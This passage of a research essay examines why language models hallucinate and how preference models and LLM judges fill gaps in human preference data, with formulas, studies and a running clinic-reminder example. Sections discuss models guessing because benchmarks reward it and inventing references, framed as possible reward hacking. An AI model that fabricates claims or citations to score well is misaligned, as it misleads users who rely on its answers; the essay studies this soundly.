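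Patterns also fail more often for some groups than for others. If a rule about older people holds in eight countries out of ten, a model that applies it everywhere will be wrong about the other two. If there is little data from those two, training will do little to correct the mistake.

### Why guessing scores better than abstaining

Developers could in principle train a model to say "I don't know" when it has too little evidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise abstains would never hallucinate. They argue that models guess instead because tests reward guessing.

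Suppose a model has a 55% chance of being right about which draft patients prefer. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing scores 0.55 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. If the test deducts three points for a wrong answer, guessing scores 0.55 − (0.45 × 3) = −0.80 on average, so abstaining is better. In general, if the test deducts *L* points for a wrong answer, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

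Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets three or four points, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets five or six. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one containing invented claims.

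OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns below show how many points each model would earn per 100 questions with a penalty of zero, one or three points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No cost | Cost of 1 | Cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
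| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) updated the theory in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They tested a simple remedy on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. The researchers propose stating in the question how the test scores mistakes and abstentions, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

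The remedy would probably work less well for preferences. Random guesses at a birthday can be detected because two of them will almost always differ, but two guesses about what older Estonians prefer may well agree because both come from the same stereotype.

The scoring argument also needs some changes to apply to preferences. SimpleQA has an answer key, but there is none for what older Estonians like. A human rater who compares two replies to the clinic manager usually can't check either of them, so a wrong guess may earn as much reward as a right one. The incentive to guess would then be stronger than in the 55% example, because the reward wouldn't depend on the chance of being right. This assumes that raters prefer a definite answer to an honest "I don't know", which may not always be true. If the format allows only "A" or "B", the model has to guess regardless of the incentives.

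### Objections and tests

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) objects that incentives are the wrong explanation. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, must always produce some continuation of a text and has no internal way to detect that it lacks knowledge, so even "I don't know" is just another learned phrase. In their view, only an external system that checks claims against a trusted source and blocks those that fail can eliminate hallucinations.

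They are right that better incentives don't supply missing facts. A model that learns to abstain still can't tell the clinic which draft to send. But GPT-5-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA's questions and made far fewer errors than o4-mini, which suggests that training can teach models when to hold back. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. An external check would be of limited use for preferences anyway, since it needs a trusted source, and the problem arises because there often isn't one.

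*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive explanation on invented references. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 openly available models, one from each of four training stages in three model families. A third of the questions called for well-known works, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third for works that don't exist. For the obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated or misused reference rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% at the end of training, partly because pretrained models rarely gave references. In one family, 5% of the pretrained model's answers contained a reference, compared with 76% of the finished model's.

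Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be steepest for obscure works, where real references are hardest to recall and models might be most likely to invent them. But the increase was not significantly steeper for obscure works than for well-known ones, which is evidence against the simple explanation that training teaches models to cover up gaps in their knowledge. The wording of the request had a clearer effect. Asking for at least two references raised the fabrication rate from 34% to 74% in models with later training, and lowered it from 9% to under 1% in models that had only been pretrained. Fabrication was 28 percentage points lower when the prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning references, so length accounts for only part of the increase.

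Naboulsi concludes that rewards may be the cause but that the study doesn't prove it, because the models may just have been following the instruction to cite something. Settling this would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. Still, the result suggests that if the clinic's manager asks for a recommendation backed by two studies of older Estonians, the model may be more likely to invent studies than if the manager asks only for a recommendation.

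The role of scarcity can also be challenged. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models often have the relevant facts but follow a more common association instead. In one of their examples, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models say to walk, because short distances usually go with walking, and overlook that the car has to get there too.

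For their main test, they wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked models from four companies which scientist each one described. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. They also asked each model separately about the decisive fact for each scientist. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of errors came on descriptions for which it had answered both of these questions correctly. It had got both wrong in at most 5.5% of errors.

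The researchers chose scientists whom models have a lot of information about, those with Wikipedia pages, and they exclude invention due to missing knowledge from their conclusions. These figures therefore don't show that missing knowledge is a minor cause of hallucination in general. The researchers also couldn't see the models' training data, so they didn't measure how common any association was in it. Fame, a rough substitute, didn't explain the errors, since models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

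If the same thing happens with preferences, a model could be trained on a good survey of older Estonians and still repeat the more common claim that old people like formality. Adding such a survey to the training data might then change little, while including it with the question might help more. When Hu and colleagues included both scientists' profiles in the question, the highest error rate fell from 37% to 3.4%, and six of the eight model versions they tested made no mistakes.

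## What a preference model says where it has few human comparisons

A preference model scores any answer, so it would score both of the clinic's drafts even if no rater had ever judged an appointment reminder. The scores look the same whether thousands of human judgments support them or none do.

### From comparisons to scores

Most preference models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

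P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here *x* is the prompt, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the model's scores for the two answers, and *e* is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probability, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own.

Training tries to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss:

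loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The sum runs over all *n* comparisons, and ln is the natural logarithm. A comparison adds about 0.05 to the sum if the model gave the chosen answer a probability of 95%, and about 3 if the model gave it 5%.

To build a preference model, developers start from a pretrained language model, which converts any text into a long list of numbers, its features. They replace the last layer, which predicts words, with one that combines the features into a single score, so the model can score any text. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out that human comparisons typically cover a small part of the possible prompts and answers, and that the data don't directly constrain the model outside that part.

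### Two raters, 200 raters and none

Suppose two raters compare the clinic's drafts and both choose the formal one. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the drafts' scores grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap and a 100% probability that a rater chooses the formal draft. The best fit is the same if 200 out of 200 raters choose it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that the loss sometimes has no minimum, and they add a penalty on large scores to give it one. The penalty makes the gap between the drafts' scores finite, but the gap may be no smaller with two raters than with 200. Because the loss is an average, a penalty of fixed strength produces the same gap in both cases if these drafts are the only data.

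A statistician could instead start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of patients who prefer the formal draft as equally likely. If *k* out of *n* raters choose that draft, the estimated share is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

| Raters choosing the formal draft | Best Bradley-Terry fit | Estimate with a uniform prior | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 75% | 29% to 99% |
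| 200 of 200 | 100% | 99.5% | 98% to 100% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 47% to 53% |
| Nobody asked | any value | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |

The last two rows have the same estimate, but the clinic should respond to them differently. If patients are evenly split, the clinic could let each of them choose a style, but if nobody has asked them, it should ask some. The range in the last column distinguishes these two cases, and a standard preference model doesn't output a range.

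When no rater has compared two responses, the loss is the same whatever the gap between their scores, so the data don't limit the model's answer. It might give a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first response, which looks like disagreement, or 95%, which looks like consensus. The output depends on what the model learned from other comparisons and on the pretrained model it started from.

### Features that carry over

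If raters often preferred longer answers to coding questions, the model may score long answers higher on every topic. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this length bias in preference models trained on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes as preferred. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where users had preferred the longer answer but only 57% on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. More data slowly raised the second figure while the first stayed roughly level. Users tended to prefer longer answers, but the models favored them more often than users did.

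The clinic's chatty draft explains why the check-up matters, so it is probably the longer one. A preference model with little relevant data might favour it only because it is longer.

Extrapolation can also work well. In the same study, a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board predicted people's choices between chatbot answers 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for one trained on the whole site. People who vote on proofs and people who chat with assistants probably share some standards, such as clarity and completeness. That is some reason to trust a preference model that marks down a reminder with no date, but little reason to trust it on whether a 75-year-old likes being addressed by first name, since votes on proofs contain almost no information about that.

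### Leanings inherited from pretraining

A preference model also keeps some of the leanings of the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two preference models that the same developer trained on the same comparisons. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom".

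The researchers tested ten leading preference models, all built on Gemma or Llama, with 54 versions of such questions, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. They scored every word in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer. On average, the ten highest-scoring words from Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words before training on preferences.

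To see how much human data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own Gemma-based and Llama-based models with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third, then stopped closing. Across runs of different sizes, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between two models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserves abilities of the original language model and may have preserved its leanings too.

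These totals are larger than many human datasets, including HelpSteer3-Preference. But 100,000 isn't a general threshold, because the experiments used small models, one-word answers and a single contrast between values. Other leanings might need more or less data.

When two models trained on the same judgments still differ on freedom and love, the difference can't come from the raters. The pretraining text contains some information about what people value, so a tendency inherited from it may have some basis. But different pretrained models have different tendencies, so any one model's tendency is weak evidence about people in general. The same applies if a preference model favors formal reminders mostly because of its pretrained base.

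### How much more data helps

In the best-known early study of how preference models improve with data, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large preference model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters and trained smaller models on its choices. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the models, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

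The figure of 2,000 is now mainly of historical interest, because it came from GPT-3-generation models and an artificial rater that never contradicted itself. Newer models start from a much better position. WorldPM reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on only about 7,000 comparisons, predicted human choices between chatbot answers 63.3% of the time. Trained on a different collection of about 800,000, it reached 66.2%. For a model ten times larger, the figures were 64.8% and 68.1%. Over a hundred times more data went with a gain of only about three percentage points, though the collections differ in more than size.

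Training first on forum votes helped most when human comparisons were scarce. It raised the smaller model's accuracy by 1.6 points with 7,000 comparisons and by 0.6 points with 800,000.

With forum votes alone, the study's models became steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors as the number of votes grew towards 15 million. Larger models also improved at recognising correct answers in mathematics and coding. But on three tests of subjective preference, which used judgments from chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4, more votes brought no lasting improvement and sometimes made predictions worse.

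Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. With more training, their models relied less on length, while some of the judges liked long answers. When the researchers controlled for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the middle-sized one on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't help, and they leave the reason open. Disagreement among raters probably explains part of this, because it limits how well any single score can predict individual choices, but it can't explain why some predictions became worse. A simpler possibility is that StackExchange votes contain little information about what these other judges like, so millions more votes barely improve the model's predictions.

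A newer scaling law describes how much answers improve when a developer selects them by a preference model's scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

*σ* √(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *σ* is how much true quality varies between answers, *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and *K* limits how far the assistant may move from its original behaviour. If every answer is relevant and *K* is large, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only about 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, though a large preference model again stood in for people.

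One step of the proof shows that the expected quality of an answer that appears in no comparison stays at the overall average, whatever the raters said about other answers. The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so comparisons involving a formal bank letter give no information about a formal clinic reminder. Under that assumption, an accurate preference model would give all unrated answers the same score. Real preference models give them different scores, and the differences are informative only if preferences carry over from the rated answers.

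### Disagreement behind a single score

Even with unlimited data, a preference model can be wrong about what most people prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the model's input, such as the rater's age, income, mood or instructions. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer from the set.

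This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose the clinic adds a third, neutral draft. From best to worst, 60% of patients rank the drafts formal, neutral, chatty, and the other 40% rank them neutral, chatty, formal. The neutral draft is preferred to the formal one by 40% of patients and to the chatty one by all of them, an average of 70%. The formal draft is preferred to each of the others by 60%. If raters judge every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model will score the neutral draft highest. The best fit predicts that 58% of patients prefer the neutral draft to the formal one, but 60% actually prefer the formal one.

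Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly pleases the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money.

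#### Separate estimates for each pair

A developer can avoid the error in the three-draft example with a general preference model, which predicts a probability for each pair of answers directly instead of subtracting one score from another. But this flexibility can require more data. Formenti and colleagues compare the two approaches for *m* answers to one prompt, with *n* judgments of each pair. Their upper bounds on the largest error in any pair's predicted probability, which hold with probability 1 − *δ*, are:

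- separate estimates for each pair: √(ln(*m*(*m* − 1)/*δ*) / (2*n*))
- one score per answer: √(2(*m* − 1) ln(2*m*/*δ*) / (*nm*²))

The ratio between the two bounds grows roughly with the square root of *m*. With 100 answers, 100 judgments of each pair and *δ* at 5%, the bound is about 25 percentage points for separate estimates of each pair and about 4 for scoring each answer. Scoring does better because every comparison involving an answer helps estimate its score, while a separate estimate uses only the judgments of that one pair.

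This simplified example shows how large errors could be, and it assumes that one score per answer correctly describes people's preferences. That assumption is false for the three drafts, so with more data, separate estimates would approach the true 60% while the single-score model would stay wrong. Neither approach by itself shows whether the model lacks data or people disagree, because both output one probability per pair, and 50% could still mean either.

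#### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends on something hidden, such as who is judging. They tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In the version that learns a mean and a variance, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict, even though it had no information about which instructions each rater had followed.

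The spread also helped in scoring answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary preference model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. Judging answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

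The method can detect disagreement, but it doesn't detect a lack of data. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that it doesn't try to model uncertainty from limited data, and that the spread needn't disappear even with infinite data. If nobody has rated any reminders, the spread for a reminder is extrapolated from other answers, just as the score is. The test also used two openly different sets of instructions. A difference in taste between younger and older raters might be much harder to detect, especially if very few raters are old.

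Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a further problem with learning a spread from comparisons. If 60% of raters prefer the formal draft, a Bradley-Terry model can only represent this as a small gap of about 0.4. The gap is the same whether everyone finds the drafts nearly equal or two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. A model with a mean and a standard deviation for each answer could in principle tell these cases apart. It predicts

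P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where r_A and r_B are the mean scores, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. But doubling all four numbers leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons can't reveal how large the spread really is.

The researchers fix the scale with two extra labels per answer, which record whether the answer's quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and half of all judgments put an answer above 1. If 84% put it above 0, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% do, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, which is a sign of more disagreement. On four datasets with divided judgments, the method did better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

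It also addresses only disagreement. In the experiments, the extra labels came from other preference models or from judge models, because existing datasets rarely include extra labels from people. The estimated spread therefore depends partly on what those models have learned, and it may not match how divided people are.

### Detecting ignorance

Other methods try to measure how much uncertainty limited human data adds to a score. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of them and puts an upper and a lower bound around each score. If the formal draft scores 1 ± 0.8 and the chatty one 0 ± 0.8, the gap could be from −0.6 to 2.6. The model would then predict that between 35% and 93% of raters prefer the formal draft, while an ordinary preference model would give a single figure of 73%.

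One of the four, a Bayesian linear head, shows clearly where such bounds come from. It calculates the uncertainty of a score as

*u* = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where *z* is the list of the answer's features and *H* records how much the two answers in each rated pair differed on every feature, plus a small constant, *λ*. Take a single feature, formality, with *λ* at 0.01. If no rated pair ever differed in formality, the uncertainty for an answer with one unit of it is 10. If 1,000 pairs differed by one unit, it falls to about 0.03. The method thus responds directly to gaps in the comparisons.

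The other three methods measure how much several versions of a model disagree. One trains 20 small networks on top of the same language model, another trains eight lightly modified copies of it, and the third runs one model 20 times with random parts switched off. The idea is that models trained on the same data should disagree more where that data doesn't settle the question.

*RewardUQ* found that no method was best overall and that the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was typically within 10 percentage points, although the researchers attribute the smaller gains from larger models to overconfidence. These tests used a standard benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning,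 so they don't show whether the bounds are reliable for groups that supplied little data.

All four methods are meant to detect ignorance, and they treat differences between raters as random noise in the labels. They also don't account for having few raters, because the formula for *u* counts comparisons rather than people. A thousand judgments from one person narrow the bounds as much as a thousand from different people, so the bounds can be very narrow even when they reflect the tastes of only a handful of contractors. The clinic could not tell from the bounds that none of those contractors was over 70.

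Formenti and colleagues tested whether preference models make more mistakes where their predictions differ more. They trained five models on separate sets of prompts, then compared the models' average prediction with the correct label on 37,614 new comparisons. The average was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where the models differed least, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they differed most. The models differed more on a randomly chosen mistake than on a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

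So the spread is a useful but rough warning that the model has too little data. A simpler signal, how close the average prediction was to 50%, did slightly better, at 71%. But it can't separate a lack of data from disagreement between people, because the average is near 50% in both cases. A language model supplied the correct labels in this experiment, so the results measure how well the signals predict departures from one consistent judge. The signals might work less well with real people, who disagree.

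*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) tracks two kinds of uncertainty separately. It treats the spread between several models as a sign of limited data, and the spread between several people's ratings of the same item as a sign of disagreement. It then lowers its confidence in options where either spread is high. The second measure requires repeated human ratings, which most preference datasets lack, and it can't be calculated for a question nobody has rated.

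Any method that relies on differences between preference models can also miss a leaning they share. If all of them start from Llama, they may all favour freedom over love, and their close agreement would make it look as though the data established this preference. Comparing preference models built on different language models would reveal some of these leanings, as it did for Christian and colleagues, but not those common to all the language models.

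## When a language model's guess replaces the human label

Developers who have too few human comparisons often use a judge model, a language model that compares or grades answers, to generate more comparisons. Its output may be only a guess about what people would prefer, but after a few processing steps it looks the same as a record of a person's choice.

### From guess to reward

Suppose a company wants to train an assistant to write messages for clinics. It has 10,000 pairs of draft reminders but no patients to rate them, so it asks a judge model which draft in each pair older patients would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For one pair, the judge gives the formal draft a probability of 55% and the chatty draft 45%, so it picks the formal draft. A script then saves the prompt with the formal draft labeled "chosen" and the chatty draft labeled "rejected".

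Unless the company adds a column for it, the saved row doesn't show that no patient was asked. Saving only the label also discards the judge's uncertainty, which is common. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a judge's own probabilities left 43% of pairs uncertain. If the company's judge favours formality by 55% to 45% on every similar pair and always gives its likelier answer, every row will favour formality and the evidence will look unanimous.

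A preference model then learns from the rows. Its training formula uses only the chosen and rejected answers, so its scores won't show where a row came from, even if the company recorded the source in another column. Finally, training moves the assistant towards reminders with higher scores. A developer who sees a high score for a formal reminder can't tell whether it is based on patients, contractors or a 55% guess.

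Machine judgments are cheap. The project behind *JudgeLM* (2023) spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, or four cents each. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that developers use judges' verdicts for reward modelling, filtering synthetic data and other parts of post-training. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat these verdicts as the truth or correct them by rule of thumb.

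People who reuse a dataset can also forget where its labels came from. GPT-4 ranked the answers in Nectar, a public dataset from 2023, yet *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* treats those rankings as ground truth when testing a method for removing a judge's bias toward long answers. The method made results slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4's own preference for detail, which meant that correcting the judge moved it away from GPT-4's rankings. The result is therefore little evidence about whether people prefer longer answers. The same researchers found that people sometimes do, using a set of summaries scored by humans.

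### Predicting preferences and applying principles

The main defence of AI feedback is that an AI judge can assess the text itself without predicting anyone's preferences. The company could ask it which reminder states the date, time and room most clearly, and the answer could be right or wrong without implying anything about what patients like. On this view, a judge can fabricate a preference claim only when it predicts people's choices.

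Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022) is the best-known early example of this principle-based approach. In a more recent example, Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a model to write research plans (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025). For each research goal, language models extracted ten requirements from a published paper. A frozen copy of the original model graded each new plan, and the reward was the share of requirements the plan met, minus a penalty for breaking the format or length limit.

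The defence is sound for specific principles and weaker for vague ones. A judge can check whether a reminder includes a room number without knowing anything about patients, but to choose the more considerate reminder, it has to guess what patients prefer. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) make a broader objection in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They argue that constitutional AI and RLAIF, a later method in which a language model labels the comparisons, both reproduce the preferences of the labelling model instead of those of the people the developer wants to serve.

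Many judge prompts fall between the two kinds. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, told their judges to assess relevance, accuracy, clarity and the use of citations, then pick the answer that best addressed the question. Their prompt included nothing about what readers prefer. But developers often substitute such verdicts for human choices, which turns a judgment about quality into a claim about preferences. Constitutional AI mixed principle-based comparisons with human ones, so a single score could reflect either.

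Judge models and people can also apply the same principles differently. In the study by Goel and colleagues, judge models agreed with experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts marked a requirement as unmet, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts marked it as met. The experts tended to mark a requirement as met even if the plan addressed it imperfectly, while the judge models did not.

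Such differences can affect the trained model. The grader in this study was poor at detecting when a plan was needlessly expensive or complicated. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's overall in 70% of their ratings, but found them more feasible in only 36%. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but those of a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer rose with them. The researchers used the version from step 100.

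The study is still good evidence for the principle-based approach because it included a check with people at the end. Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours on the comparison and rated 84% of the extracted requirements as at least necessary for a good plan. The clinic could similarly write its own principles, train on them, and then ask patients about the results.

### How often judges agree with people

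*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made the early case for using language models as a cheaper alternative to human ratings of chatbots. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two human evaluators agreed with each other. It also describes a test in which GPT-4 rated answers about meetings on a ten-point scale, but its scores distinguished only about three levels of quality when compared with human scores.

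Newer judges don't always match people more often, since the tasks differ. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how divided the voters were. If people split 70 to 30 on a typical pair, a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match only 70% of individual votes.

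Goel and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking three experts about each pair of research plans and comparing the judges with the majority.

| Judge | Agreement with expert majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three judges | 69.2% | 0.30 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance:

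kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, given how often each rater picks each side. GPT-5-Thinking's two figures imply chance agreement of about 56%, and Gemini's imply about 64%. Gemini favoured the trained model's plans more heavily, choosing them in 80% of comparisons on the full test set. The experts usually chose them too, so Gemini would have matched the experts fairly often even without looking at the plans.

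Kappa matters even more for judgments of single qualities. Claude 4 Sonnet matched the experts 78% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements, but its kappa was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. The sample was only 100 research goals, and the margins of error on overall agreement were nine to eleven percentage points, so the ranking of GPT-5-Thinking above Gemini is uncertain. The gap between those two models and Claude 4 Sonnet is more convincing.

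A judge that is unreliable on individual pairs can still be useful for averages. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini both preferred the trained model overall, as the experts did, while Claude 4 Sonnet was almost evenly split. But on plans from other sciences, where the researchers had no experts, Gemini chose the model trained for those fields in 65% of comparisons and Claude 4 Sonnet chose it in 29%. Two developers who each relied on one of these judges would have reached opposite conclusions about which model people prefer.

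### Different priorities and inconsistent answers

Judge models can disagree with people because they respond to different features of an answer or because they weigh the same features differently. Hou and colleagues studied the second possibility with 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Researchers had voted on each pair and could look up the sources the answers cited. Four judge models compared the same answers without access to the sources.

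Other things being equal, an answer whose citations were one standard deviation more varied was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win a researcher's vote. For the four judges, the increase was 5.2 to 7.5 points. An answer with more citations overall was 3.5 points less likely to win a researcher's vote, while for the judges the effect ranged from no clear change to a fall of 12.8 points. Two of the judges also strongly preferred longer answers, while the researchers had no significant preference for length. A preference model trained on these judges' verdicts would learn to reward variety in citations about three or four times as much as the researchers did. These are statistical associations, so something else about well-cited answers may explain part of them.

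*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined both possibilities on a much larger scale. It had 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and empathy. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. Agreement was lower on some of the most important qualities, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). But when all their usable verdicts on individual qualities matched, judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

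The clinic's judges would probably all rate one draft as more formal and the other as warmer, but they lack information about how much formality and warmth matter to patients over 70. Cao and colleagues found that a modest number of labels can supply this information. They kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 qualities and used reference labels to estimate how much weight each quality should have. This raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In a test on three datasets, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labels.

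This is encouraging for a clinic that could survey a few hundred patients. But the reference labels came from people for some datasets, from AI for others, and from benchmark criteria for the rest, so part of the improvement may be better agreement with other language models. The largest gain was on a benchmark with obvious differences in style, and without it the average improvement was 4.0 points.

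A model used as a judge may also give inconsistent answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's preferences, then asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $300 for room A and $260 for room B, and both cost $200. Room B should then need a $40 discount to be as attractive as room A. If the model answers, when asked to compare the rooms directly, that B could cost $20 more than A and still be as attractive, the two answers favour different rooms.

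The researchers asked each question 15 times to separate real contradictions from random variation. Depending on the model, the two methods clearly favoured different offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of 48 comparisons. The researchers also tried to fit one set of dollar values to all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

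The study has no human data. People contradict themselves in similar ways, as Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971, so a model that contradicts itself might be imitating people accurately. But if a particular traveller has a stable preference, at least one of the model's two answers misstates it. A company that saved only one answer would have no way to notice the contradiction, and the preference in its dataset would depend on which question it asked.

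### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Developers sometimes ask several judges and trust a label more if they agree. This works best when the judges make independent mistakes. If each of three judges is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if all three learned the idea that older people like formality from the same web pages, asking three of them adds almost nothing to asking one.

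The judges in *JudgeProfile* seem to share many mistakes. On average they matched the reference labels about 66.5% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, two such judges would agree with each other about 55% of the time (0.665² + 0.335²), but they agreed 74% of the time. Errors in the reference labels could explain part of the gap, because several judges may correctly agree on an answer that a careless rater got wrong. The other obvious explanation is that the judges share biases.

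The research-plan study found a similar pattern. Pairs of judges agreed 76% to 82% of the time on whether plans for one broad set of sciences fully met their requirements. The same judges agreed with experts only 39% to 59% of the time on a smaller set of machine-learning plans. The judges were stricter than the experts, and a developer who compared the judges only with one another would have missed the difference.

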